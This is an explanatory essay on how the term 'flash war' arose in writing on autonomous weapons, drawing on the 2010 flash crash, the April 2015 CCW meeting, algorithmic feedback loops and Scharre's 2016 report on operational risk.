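# The origin of the term "flash war" in writing on autonomous weapons

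## Autonomous weapons and the stock-market crash of 2010

A flash war is a conflict that starts or escalates through machine interactions too fast for people to control. It is a feared possibility, and no known war has begun this way. Writers on military technology modelled the term on "flash crash", a very fast fall in market prices that automated trading drives or worsens. "Flash crash" usually refers to the fall in US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when computers traded faster than anyone could follow. "Flash war" applies the idea to autonomous weapons, which attack without waiting for a person to pick the target. The term was in use by April 2015. Scharre (2016) used it once in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. Two years later he made it the title of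 a part of his book *Army of None*.

### Weapons and the people who control them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets using criteria written by people, but no person chooses the individual targets. For example, the crew of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon, launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar's signal and then dives on the radar. The crew knows what type of target the Harpy will attack, but not which particular radar.

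A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". Like the Harpy, the American missile HARM homes on radar signals, but an aircrew normally fires it at a particular radar they have chosen to destroy. Scharre compared the two because they differ in whether a person picks the radar, which would be true even if they had the same sensor and targeting software.

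The supervised autonomous weapon falls between them. It attacks without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, works this way in its auto-fire mode. Once the crew brings the battery to "ready", it can fire at anything its computers classify as an active threat, and the crew's job is to intervene if something goes wrong.

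These categories describe human control and have little to do with how intelligent the machine is. In Scharre's usage, a household thermostat runs "fully autonomously" while its owner is out, because nobody is there to notice a fault, while a very sophisticated weapon may still wait for a person's approval before every shot. Supervision alone does not guarantee effective control, because the supervisor needs time to receive the information, understand that the machine is misbehaving and work out what to do. If the machine acts much faster than that, the supervisor is like a driver who is allowed to grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed, which Scharre called "merely the illusion of control".

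Speed matters to war and peace, as well as to safety, because of escalation, the growth of a conflict in violence or extent. For example, an exchange of fire at a border may lead to air strikes and then to an invasion. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for how far a confrontation can continue without pushing either side to attack. It is low when each government believes that whoever strikes first will win, or that it has only minutes to respond, and higher when both can wait to find out what happened. Scharre listed "unintended escalation in a crisis" among the possible results of a failing autonomous weapon, along with civilian deaths and attacks on a military's own forces.

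In February 2016 he wrote that "autonomous weapons generally do not exist," where "generally" allowed for the Harpy, which he classed as fully autonomous. In 2026, ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* reported a Ukrainian arms maker's statement that machines had already attacked soldiers on their own, in a trial near Bakhmut. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, still described a battlefield dominated by such drones as something armies are racing towards.

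Since 2014, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2026 its 128 states parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules on the weapons, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

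### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

According to the official account, the crash began in futures and spread to shares. The futures contract was the E-mini S&P 500, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract is worth fifty dollars times the index, and the parties settle in cash when it expires. It trades only on a single electronic system that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) runs. A fund that owns shares can hedge against a fall in the market by selling E-minis, because a gain on the contracts would offset the loss on the shares.

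The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. Their staffs published a first account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), within two weeks and a final one on 30 September. In *The Flash Crash* (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the final account at length, and most of the timings below come from that account. All times are in US Eastern time.

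Stocks were falling that day before any algorithm misfired. News of the European debt crisis had unsettled investors, and the price of insurance against a Greek default was rising. The CFTC and SEC staffs nevertheless judged the early losses "significant, but not extraordinary". By mid-afternoon prices were volatile and liquidity was thinning, meaning fewer traders were offering to buy or sell near the last price.

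At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The press identified the company as Waddell & Reed, and Posner repeats the name from *The New York Times* in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The company used an automated program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, although Posner notes that one of that size would usually take more than five hours.

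*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a flaw in the 9 percent rule as a loop in which the program's selling raised trading volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. How badly the rule misfired depended on how many times buyers resold the contracts. Suppose that other traders would trade V₀ contracts a minute without the program, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times in all. If total volume is V, the program sells 0.09V, so V = V₀ + 0.09mV, and volume settles at V₀ / (1 − 0.09m). Volume rises by about a tenth if each contract changes hands once, nearly doubles at five times, and more than triples at eight. Above eleven, it would grow without limit.

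Some of the first buyers were investors who wanted the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and immediately sold either the matching shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the S&P 500 companies. Their trades carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market. Many of the remaining buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. Once they held as much as they wanted, they began to sell, largely to one another. In the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27, by the regulators' count, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. It made the market appear busy by volume, the measure a trading program might use, even though few people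 were buying.

By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard on the exchange, which the CME calls stop logic, stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many traders leave standing "stop-loss" orders, which turn into orders to sell as soon as the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can set off the next. Stop logic pauses the market if the latest price would start a chain of these orders and carry the E-mini more than six index points away. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through. The market then reopens with an auction.

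When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and shortly afterwards it began to climb, even though the program was still selling. The program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold most of the other 40,000 while the market was recovering, finishing at around 2:51. The price could rise because there were now more willing buyers, some of whom had come back during the five-second pause.

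The worst disruption in individual shares came next. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices 60 percent or more away from those of 2:40, some at one cent. The one-cent prices came from "stub quotes", offers that dealers post at levels where they never expect to trade, only to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price. When every serious offer had gone, automatic sell orders traded against the stub quotes. But about 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

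The regulators' preliminary account put the sudden drop at somewhat more than 5 percent across the market. Accounts of the crash often say nearly 10 percent in minutes, the figure Scharre gives for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies. By Posner's figures, the Dow's lowest point was nearly 990 points, or 9.1 percent, below where it had started the day, but part of that loss had built up before the crash. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level from before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

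### The dispute over causes

In May 2010, regulators had found no evidence that a typing error, hackers or terrorists had set off the crash, though they could not rule these out. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that they had singled out one firm, which had executed only sell orders between 2:32 and 2:51. By September they had concluded that this firm's large automated sale started the crash. The CME defended the seller, noting that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's volume of 5.7 million and less than 9 percent of the volume during the sale. The second figure is weak evidence, because the program was instructed to keep its share of volume at about 9 percent however wild the trading became. The CME made a stronger point when it noted that prices were falling, and the mood was bad, well before 2:32.

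Even within the CFTC, the official explanation of the crash was less definite than the headlines. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". He listed the news from Europe, high volume and volatility, and the loss of liquidity before mentioning the sale, after which "the markets went into shock".

In April 2015, when the term "flash war" was already in circulation, the US Justice Department charged a trader in London, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the market with high-frequency algorithms. The CFTC's head of enforcement, whom Scharre quotes, said that Sarao's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance between sell and buy orders, and that this imbalance was one of the conditions that led to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to spoofing, which is placing orders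 that a trader intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. His plea established that he had deceived other traders and their programs, but not how much lower prices fell because of him, and regulators had explained the crash without him in their report of September 2010.

Kirilenko and colleagues made the closest study of the high-frequency firms' role. They obtained records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with codes identifying the accounts on both sides. They used the three ordinary days to find the accounts that acted as go-betweens, trading a great deal but never building up a large position, and divided these into High Frequency Traders and slower Market Makers. Then they followed the same accounts through the crash, second by second. The Market Makers changed their behaviour when prices fell, but the relation between price changes and the High Frequency Traders' purchases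 and sales was the same on 6 May as on the days before.

That result is evidence against the popular account that trading programs malfunctioned. Both groups bought more contracts than they sold as prices fell, but they could not buy enough to absorb the selling. The combined net holdings of all these go-betweens never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days, compared with a single order to sell 75,000. In the economic theory used in the paper, go-betweens near the limit of what they can safely hold will buy more only at a much lower price. A large enough sale can then cause a crash even though nothing has happened to the companies whose shares are falling.

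The paper does not clear fast trading of blame, though. The High Frequency Traders kept up their normal behaviour, but that behaviour was already hard on everybody else. On ordinary days, when they were net buyers in a given second, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following twenty. The paper links this to "stale quote sniping", in which the fastest traders accept other traders' offers just before those traders can revise them. This practice costs slower traders a little on a quiet day, but it may do the market more harm when they are already pulling back. Comparing the firms' behaviour before and during the crash cannot show whether it did. The paper is also not fully independent of the official account, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators based part of their narrative on an early draft.

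Other researchers have emphasized different factors, and Kirilenko and colleagues review several of their studies. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that "order-flow toxicity", a measure of how likely intermediaries are to be trading with better-informed traders, was abnormal for hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was fragile before the large sale started. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and SPY may have broken down, so that arbitrageurs no longer brought buyers from one market to the other. Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds (funds that, like SPY, hold a basket of securities) that traded at stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was scattered over many venues. Accounts also differ on how the large seller traded. Nanex, a company that sells market data, maintained that the seller never submitted an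 order for immediate execution at the going price, while Menkveld and Yueshen counted about half of its orders as that type.

In the account most analysts now accept, a very large automated sale, made without regard to price, hit a nervous market with few buyers. Fast traders passed the contracts around without holding them, and computers spread the fall from one market to the next within minutes. Scharre took a similar view in 2016, writing that automated trading had "at the very least" helped to make the crash worse. It remains unclear how much Sarao contributed and whether a crash would have happened that afternoon without the big sale. No good evidence supports the stronger claim that trading algorithms, reacting only to each other, brought down a calm market.

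### Circuit breakers, and events too fast for people

A circuit breaker is a market rule that halts trading when prices move too fast. American markets had several on 6 May, but they were not coordinated. A rule from the late 1980s would have stopped all share trading if the Dow had fallen far enough, but it never reached the threshold. The CME's stop logic covered only its own futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that were moving sharply, while other exchanges went on trading the same shares at full speed. Some market participants told the CFTC and SEC staffs that this had made matters worse, because orders bypassed the slow exchange for venues with even fewer buyers. Others thought the slowdown had given buyers time to gather. The regulators did not settle the question, but they saw the problem with a safeguard that applies to only one venue.

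Two weeks after the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a limit to how far a single share could move before trading in it paused. In the six-month trial that followed, any share in the S&P 500 that rose or fell by 10 percent within five minutes would stop trading for another five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* explained. From 2013 the exchanges replaced this with a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down, which all US stock markets apply. It sets a moving band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and forbids trades outside the band, to prevent bad trades rather than halt trading after them. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading pauses.

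The largest early test came on Monday 24 August 2015, when share prices opened sharply lower in New York after falls around the world. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts that day, which is consistent with Scharre's figure of over 1,000. Exchange-traded products (mostly exchange-traded funds) accounted for 1,058 of the halts. These occurred in just 327 products, an average of more than three each, while four-fifths of exchange-traded products had none.

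According to the staff, precautions against a disorderly opening kept nearly half of the securities that the funds held from starting to trade on time on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders then had no current prices from which to work out what a fund was worth, so fund prices plunged and triggered the breakers. This cannot fully explain the disorder, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently, although all the shares listed on Nasdaq had opened on schedule. The breakers stopped trading at extreme prices, as their designers intended, but they did so over a thousand times in a day, and another safety rule had caused part of the disorder.

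Most price shocks are far smaller and shorter than either of these. The best-known attempt to count them is *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, a 2013 study by Neil Johnson, a physicist then at the University of Miami, and colleagues. They searched records of US share trading from January 2006 to February 2011 for moves in which a price ticked in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or roughly fourteen per trading day.

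Johnson and colleagues compared the price moves with the reaction time of a chess grandmaster, who needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that the king is in danger. Many of the moves were over sooner than that. Below roughly the same duration, the sizes of the crashes also stopped following the distribution that fitted the slower ones. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of a transition from a market in which people and machines trade together to one in which machines trade only with each other, because people are too slow to take part. They supported this interpretation with a model in which many simple programs, with few strategies to choose from, make the same trade at once.

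The count is reliable, but the interpretation is open to doubt. A price can tick down ten times in a fraction of a second because ten programs react to one another, or because one large sell order uses up every offer to buy on an exchange that has few of them. Golub, Keane and Poon had examined very similar events a year earlier, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), and attributed them mainly to single large orders, in particular a type that US rules allow to sweep through several exchanges at once. If they are right, many of the 18,520 events were each caused by one trader's hurried order, though they still happened too fast for a person to stop them.

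## Who first said "flash war", up to April 2015

The phrase "flash war" was in print ten months before the 2016 CNAS report, and the fear it describes is older still. Scharre usually gets credit for the phrase, either for that report or for *Army of None*. He has done a great deal to spread it, and years later he was still explaining it through stock trading and flash crashes in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

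### Warnings without the phrase

Two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an academic group that favours a ban on autonomous weapons, each gave an early warning. They were Peter Asaro, a philosopher of science at the New School in New York and a co-founder of the group, and Mark Gubrud, a physicist.

ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay that Gubrud apparently wrote in about 2012, already contains most of the later argument. He feared that violence would start through the "unanticipated interactions of proliferating systems pitted in confrontation with one another". In a footnote he distinguished three ways a machine might start it: because its designers intended it to, because of a bug, or because machines facing each other interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The third can happen without a fault in any of the machines, so testing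 each side's weapons separately might not reveal the danger. He thought that keeping such a confrontation stable would be a hard engineering problem, and that the engineers would be in different countries, working against each other. He also expected that the more countries relied on automated systems for protection against the enemy's, the more timid they would become about dismantling them. He made no comparison with stock markets. He discussed speed mainly in connection with ships' anti-missile guns, which have to fire too quickly for a person to control each shot.

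Asaro's earliest dated remark of this kind appeared in The Daily Beast on 30 May 2013: "Autonomous systems interacting with each other competitively can escalate quickly and unpredictably." The quotation does not mention markets, but he did compare weapons with trading programs in two other press interviews. He cited the flash crash in *Keep ‘Killer Robots’ off the Battlefield, Canada Urged* and cited it again in *How Real-Life AI Rivals 'Terminator'*, from the news site Live Science, as a precedent for "unpredictable interactions" between weapons. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reproduces extracts from both without dates, so they do not show that Asaro was the first to make the comparison.

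In *Stopping killer robots* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Gubrud (2014) treated the danger to peace as a main reason to ban autonomous weapons. In the abstract, he urged opponents to warn of the danger to "global peace and security", and not only to object that such weapons offend humanity and conscience. He also complained that people were recycling Cold War claims to justify a robotic arms race. The abstract does not mention interacting systems or trading algorithms, so it is weaker evidence of priority than the essay of about 2012.

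Scharre was writing about escalation well before he compared it to a market crash. In July 2014, he listed "fratricide, civilian casualties, and inadvertent escalation" as risks of autonomous systems gone wrong in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, a two-part post for the legal site Just Security. His example was the Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents in 2003, largely because people did not completely understand how it worked. The example explains how a weapon might kill its own side's pilots, but he offered no similar account of how one might escalate a conflict.

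### Three days in April 2015

The second CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva on Monday 13 April 2015. From 12 to 14 April, the term "flash war" appeared in three articles and a speech.

The earliest known use is by Velez-Green (2015), who was then a research intern in CNAS's 20YY Warfare Initiative, the programme that Scharre directed. He was writing for Defense One, an American news site on military affairs. In Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, he argued that autonomous weapons could cut people out of decisions about escalation. A single engagement might then spiral out of control, especially where several such weapons reacted to each other. "Instead of a flash crash," he wrote, "LAWS could start a 'flash war.'" (LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapon systems", is the diplomats' term.)

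The date of this article matters because the other uses followed quickly. CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography of writing on autonomous weapons, gives Sunday 12 April, as does a copy on an Indian strategy blog. *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015), the think tank's own notice of the article, gives 14 April. The earlier date is more likely, since CNAS could easily have posted its notice two days after the article it links to.

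Velez-Green saw benefits in autonomous weapons and did not campaign for a ban. Six weeks before the Defense One article, he had written about a South Korean sentry robot as a way to prevent war, and he ended the article by saying that autonomous weapons had "great potential to promote strategic stability". He wanted militaries to ask how a given weapon could malfunction, and whether it would operate alongside other autonomous weapons, including friendly and neutral ones.

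In his speech to the delegates on the Monday, published as CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre observed that most discussion so far had been about how autonomous weapons would change the conduct of war. He asked the delegates to think also about what might start a war. He expected the first autonomous weapons to appear where there are few civilians, for example under the sea, in space or in cyberspace. That might reassure a diplomat concerned only with civilian deaths, but Scharre said that weapons in such places "could be quite troubling" for stability.

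He then turned to the flash crash, in which he said an automated trade had interacted with high-frequency algorithms too fast for people to intervene. He said autonomous weapons might produce equally unexpected results when they interacted with an uncontrolled environment and with each other, and that hacking, false data or human error could make matters worse. Countries were unlikely to share their algorithms, so he suggested that they discuss "rules of the road" for building autonomy into weapons. "A 'flash war' would benefit no one," he said, which was also an argument for negotiating, since even rival governments have a common interest in avoiding a war that none of them chose.

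Earlier in the speech Scharre had given three reasons why a military might want autonomous weapons: speed, jammed communications, and the fear that an adversary might build them first. At least 30 countries already had defences with supervised autonomous modes, because rockets and missiles could arrive too fast and in too great a number for human operators. Speed was therefore both a reason to want the weapons and a source of the danger, so a government that slowed its weapons down to remove the danger would also give up some of what it wanted them for.

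The phrase appeared again on the Tuesday, in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), by Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist. They warned of "fratricides, civilian casualties, or unintended escalation in a crisis – potentially even a 'flash war.'" This is nearly Scharre's list from July 2014, with the new phrase added at the end. Velez-Green and Scharre's speech had stressed opposing weapons reacting to one another, while Scharre and Horowitz described a slightly different cause, "a host of autonomous systems malfunctioning", perhaps after an enemy had hacked them. From its first week, the phrase covered escalation from either cause.

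Gubrud was in Geneva too, where he delivered ICRAC's opening statement. On the Tuesday he published a report on the meeting in The New Atlantis (2015), a journal on technology and society. He wrote that, at a recent roundtable Scharre hosted at CNAS, he had stressed the danger of armed autonomous systems from different nations interacting, and had illustrated it with automated trading "at speeds beyond human control". He misdated the crash to 6 March. He also noted that the comparison was limited because the market recovered most of its loss, which would not happen if nuclear powers fought a "flash war".

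All four texts attribute the crash to automated trading systems, and none mentions that traders were already nervous that afternoon. The omission also matters for the idea of a flash war, because automated systems may cause a disaster only when a situation is already tense.

### Who deserves the credit

Velez-Green's is the earliest known publication to use the term, but he may not have coined it. Scharre presumably prepared his speech before the weekend, and Velez-Green worked in his programme. The two also shared other vocabulary. Velez-Green wanted to keep a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker", Scharre and Horowitz used the same term two days later, and Gubrud heard Scharre speak of a "human fuse" in Geneva. These people had probably been discussing the idea, and any of them, or someone else in the discussion, could have coined the phrase.

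Gubrud claimed only to have drawn the analogy at the roundtable. The words "flash war" come two sentences later, in a comment on what would happen to nuclear powers, and he did not say he had used them at CNAS. By the time he wrote this, he had also attended the session at which Scharre spoke, so he may have been repeating his own expression or using Scharre's.

Gubrud's claim to the analogy itself is credible. He made it in public, soon after the event, and named the host, who could have contradicted him. It also fits the change in Scharre's writing. In July 2014 Scharre wrote about escalation without mentioning markets, and in April 2015 he wrote about both together. Gubrud had an interest in the matter, since he complained in the same post that critics, "including yours truly", had been raising the problem for years. The essay of about 2012 supports that complaint. But Scharre could have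 thought of the comparison without help, as Asaro may have done. The flash crash of May 2010 was a famous example for anyone worried about fast machines reacting to each other.

An earlier use of the phrase may still turn up. Gubrud's personal blog is a natural place to look, because in *The New Atlantis* he referred readers to a post there about his exchanges with Scharre over the previous few months. Gubrud (2015), a *Bulletin* article published on 12 April, the same day as Velez-Green's, describes some of the same exchanges. It is about where to draw the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it warns of an arms race and threats to crisis stability, but it does not contain "flash war". The phrase would have been useful to him there, so its absence is slight evidence that he had not yet adopted it.

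The evidence so far suggests that the phrase originated in a small circle around CNAS by the spring of 2015. Velez-Green published it first, and Gubrud has a good but unconfirmed claim to have brought the stock-market comparison to Scharre's roundtable.

### The textbook that cost $23.6 million

Of the four texts, only Velez-Green's explains in any detail how a loop between machines could grow. His first example in Defense One was a price war on Amazon. On 18 April 2011, the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on insect genetics, passed $23.6 million because two booksellers were using programs that set their prices based on each other's. One seller always charged 1.27059 times the other's price, while the second slightly undercut the first by always charging 0.9983 times its price.

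Suppose the cheaper seller starts at $35. The more expensive seller then asks $44.47, the cheaper one raises its price to $44.40, and the more expensive one goes to $56.41. Each full round multiplies the price by 1.27059 × 0.9983, or about 1.268, so after *n* rounds the cheaper seller's price is 35 × 1.268ⁿ dollars. It doubles roughly every three rounds. It is under $400 after ten rounds, about $4,000 after twenty, and around $21 million after 56. The next round takes it past $23.6 million.

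Neither program malfunctioned. If the cheaper seller had kept its price at $35, the more expensive one would have set its price at $44.47 and left it there. The absurd price came from the two rules acting together, and each bookseller could have tested its own program thoroughly without discovering the problem.

Suppose one side answers every action with one *a* times as large, and the other side answers with one *b* times as large. After *n* rounds, the original action has been multiplied by (*ab*)ⁿ. If *ab* is greater than 1, the exchange keeps escalating. If it is 1, the exchange stays at the same level, and if it is less than 1, the exchange dies down. The selling program of May 2010 had a comparable threshold, which depended on how often buyers resold each contract.

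The cheaper bookseller always set its price slightly below the other's, but this restraint made almost no difference. To stop the rise, it would have had to charge less than about 79 percent of the other's price. Similarly, a state that programs its weapons to respond a little less than proportionately could fail to stop an escalation if its opponent's weapons respond with a quarter more than they receive. The state might not know that its restraint is insufficient, because it can see its own *a* but not the opponent's *b*, which is why Scharre's remark about unshared algorithms matters so much to the argument.

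A loop runs away if the product is greater than 1, however fast the rounds are. If the booksellers' programs had changed their prices once a day, 56 rounds would have taken eight weeks, and anyone who looked at the page in that time could have ended the spiral. At a thousand rounds a second, they would have taken less than a tenth of a second, too little time for anyone to notice and stop the loop. A flash war would need both a product greater than 1 and rounds too short for people to follow.

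Missile batteries also face limits that the booksellers' programs did not. Posting a price of $23.6 million cost the sellers nothing, but missiles run out, and each attack may destroy some of the launchers that would have answered it, so *a* and *b* should fall as the fighting goes on. A loop between missile batteries might therefore stop by itself, although it could do terrible damage first.

### Two states that hack back

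That objection applies less to Velez-Green's second loop, because software can be used again. This loop concerns "active cyber defences", which may include hacking back (tracing an intrusion to its source and attacking that source). He acknowledged that hacking back was extremely difficult and was neither current nor expected American policy. But he argued that cyberattacks move so fast that both offence and defence have to be highly automated.

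In his scenario, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's computer infrastructure without waiting for a person. A's defences register an attack and respond in kind, which starts a loop. Velez-Green saw two ways for it to spread. The growing volume of attacks could cross an automatic "redline", a threshold beyond which a system is programmed to retaliate against additional networks. Even without such a rule, attacks could knock out the networks involved and new ones could come online to retaliate. In the condition above, a redline is a point at which *a* or *b* suddenly jumps. Two systems might exchange attacks at a steady level for some time, and look safe, until one of them crossed a redline.

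Velez-Green thought that people might fail to end the conflict even if they intervened early. He called their situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. If B's operators stop hacking back, A may exploit B's networks, and B may do the same if A's operators stop. Without trust or a way to enforce a mutual halt, neither side wants to stop first.

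This is probably not always a prisoner's dilemma. In a true one, one country would gain by continuing its attacks even if it were certain that the other would stop. That may describe a country that broke in to steal secrets and still wants them. But the country it robbed may only want the attacks to end, and would stop if it could be sure that the other would too. When both sides feel that way, the obstacle is uncertainty, and a reliable line of communication might be enough to remove it. Velez-Green may also have overstated how exposed the first country to stop would be, since a country that stops retaliating can still block intruders, repair its systems and disconnect the most important ones.

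His remedy was to keep a person in the loop from the start, so that no machine could widen a conflict without approval. He cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false missile warning in 1983. He admitted that people also make mistakes, as when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, but thought they could at least keep one tragedy from growing into a catastrophe. His comparison with circuit breakers is not exact, because the market's breakers are automatic, and exchanges use them because people are too slow. A person who must approve each response protects against a runaway loop by slowing every round. This works when neither government wants the loop, but it does much less when each expects to gain by continuing, as in the cyber conflict Velez-Green himself described.

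In his *Bulletin* article of the same day, Gubrud proposed a rule that would act earlier. He suggested that a treaty could permit automated defences against incoming munitions, under human supervision and with limited range, but forbid them to return fire on their own. He wanted to keep defensive systems from turning into offensive ones. The rule would also break the loop, because a weapon that destroys an incoming missile without attacking the launcher gives the enemy's machines no new attack to respond to. The governments would have to agree on the rule before a crisis, but neither would need to be the first to stop once a crisis had begun.

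## How the 2016 report gets from one fault to mass fratricide

Most of *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which Scharre published on 29 February 2016, is about mass fratricide rather than flash war. Fratricide is the military term for killing one's own side. In mass fratricide, a single fault, often one that identical weapons share, causes many attacks on a military's own forces. This could happen without any opposing machines, but like a flash war it requires weapons that do a great deal of harm before anyone can stop them.

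The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, paid for the research. Scharre wrote for defence professionals, including the officials who decide whether to buy autonomous weapons and the commanders who would have to use them. He considered only safety, leaving aside law and ethics. He assumed that an autonomous weapon could do its job lawfully in most conditions, at least in places without civilians, such as under the sea, and asked how much more dangerous it would be than a similar weapon that waits for a person's approval. Even readers who expect the machines to be accurate can accept that assumption, which made his argument harder to dismiss.

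John Borrie, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, treated autonomous weapons as a safety problem before Scharre did. In October 2014 he gave a talk in New York on catastrophic accidents in complex systems and human control of weapons. Scharre cited the talk as a related analysis and thanked Borrie for comments on the report. He also credited Borrie with the point that an autonomous weapon could cause serious trouble without attacking the wrong target. If it stopped responding to commands, it would be like a "mad guard dog". Its own side would have to treat the area around it as a minefield, and the area could be very large.

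### How much harm before someone stops it

Scharre divided risk into the probability of a failure and its consequences. He accepted that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, so his case rested mainly on the consequences. The failure that worried him was an "unintended engagement", the Pentagon's term for an attack on people or objects that the weapon's operators did not mean to attack. He used "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing weapon can do before it stops or a person corrects it.

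Damage potential depends on the hazard of each attack, which is greater for a 2,000-pound bomb than for a taser. It also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how long people take to correct it, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A bomber that can cross oceans with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. A military also has to count all the weapons of the same type operating at once, because a flaw in the software of one is probably present in the others.

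A simple formula captures most of this reasoning, though Scharre did not give one. Suppose a faulty weapon attacks *r* times a minute and people need *t* minutes to correct it. It can make *rt* wrongful attacks in that time, unless it first uses up its magazine of *M* shots. If *n* weapons share the fault, the total is at most *n* × min(*M*, *rt*), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

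For example, in a hypothetical fleet of fifty drones, each drone carries eight missiles and can fire one every two minutes. If the operators need six minutes to stop them, each drone makes three wrongful attacks and the fleet makes 150. If the operators have lost contact, each drone fires all eight missiles and the total is 400. A drone runs out of missiles in sixteen minutes, so a supervisor who needs twenty minutes to work out what is wrong would not prevent any of the attacks. When operators can stop the drones in less than sixteen minutes, each minute they save prevents 25 attacks across the fleet.

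These totals are upper limits because they assume that every drone encounters the conditions that trigger the fault and always has something within reach that it can mistake for a target. The real number could be much lower, particularly if the drones are spread over a wide area with few friendly forces.

To show what difference human approval makes, Scharre compared HARM and the Harpy with two hypothetical radar-hunting drones. He supposed that the targeting software all four shared had begun to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

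| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A person approves each target the drone finds | Long enough to search a wide area | One for each mistaken approval |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

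HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one wrong target, but the Harpy is more likely to find one because it searches a wider area for much longer. Once a crew realises something is wrong, it can stop launching either weapon, though it may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. The two drones differ more, because a person might approve the semi-autonomous drone's first mistaken attack but refuse the next, while the fully autonomous drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

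Unlike a Harpy, a drone can also return to base. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but a military might send a drone on patrol during a crisis, before anyone has decided to fight. If the drone were fully autonomous, it could start the fighting by attacking an enemy radar that its software had identified correctly but that its government did not want to attack.

### Why testing cannot remove every fault

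Good engineering makes failures rarer, but Scharre thought it could not prevent them all. He took his reasoning from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in dangerous industries. Perrow called an accident "normal" if it becomes inevitable over time in a complex and tightly coupled system, even if it is very rare. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means that one failure spreads to the next part before anyone can react.

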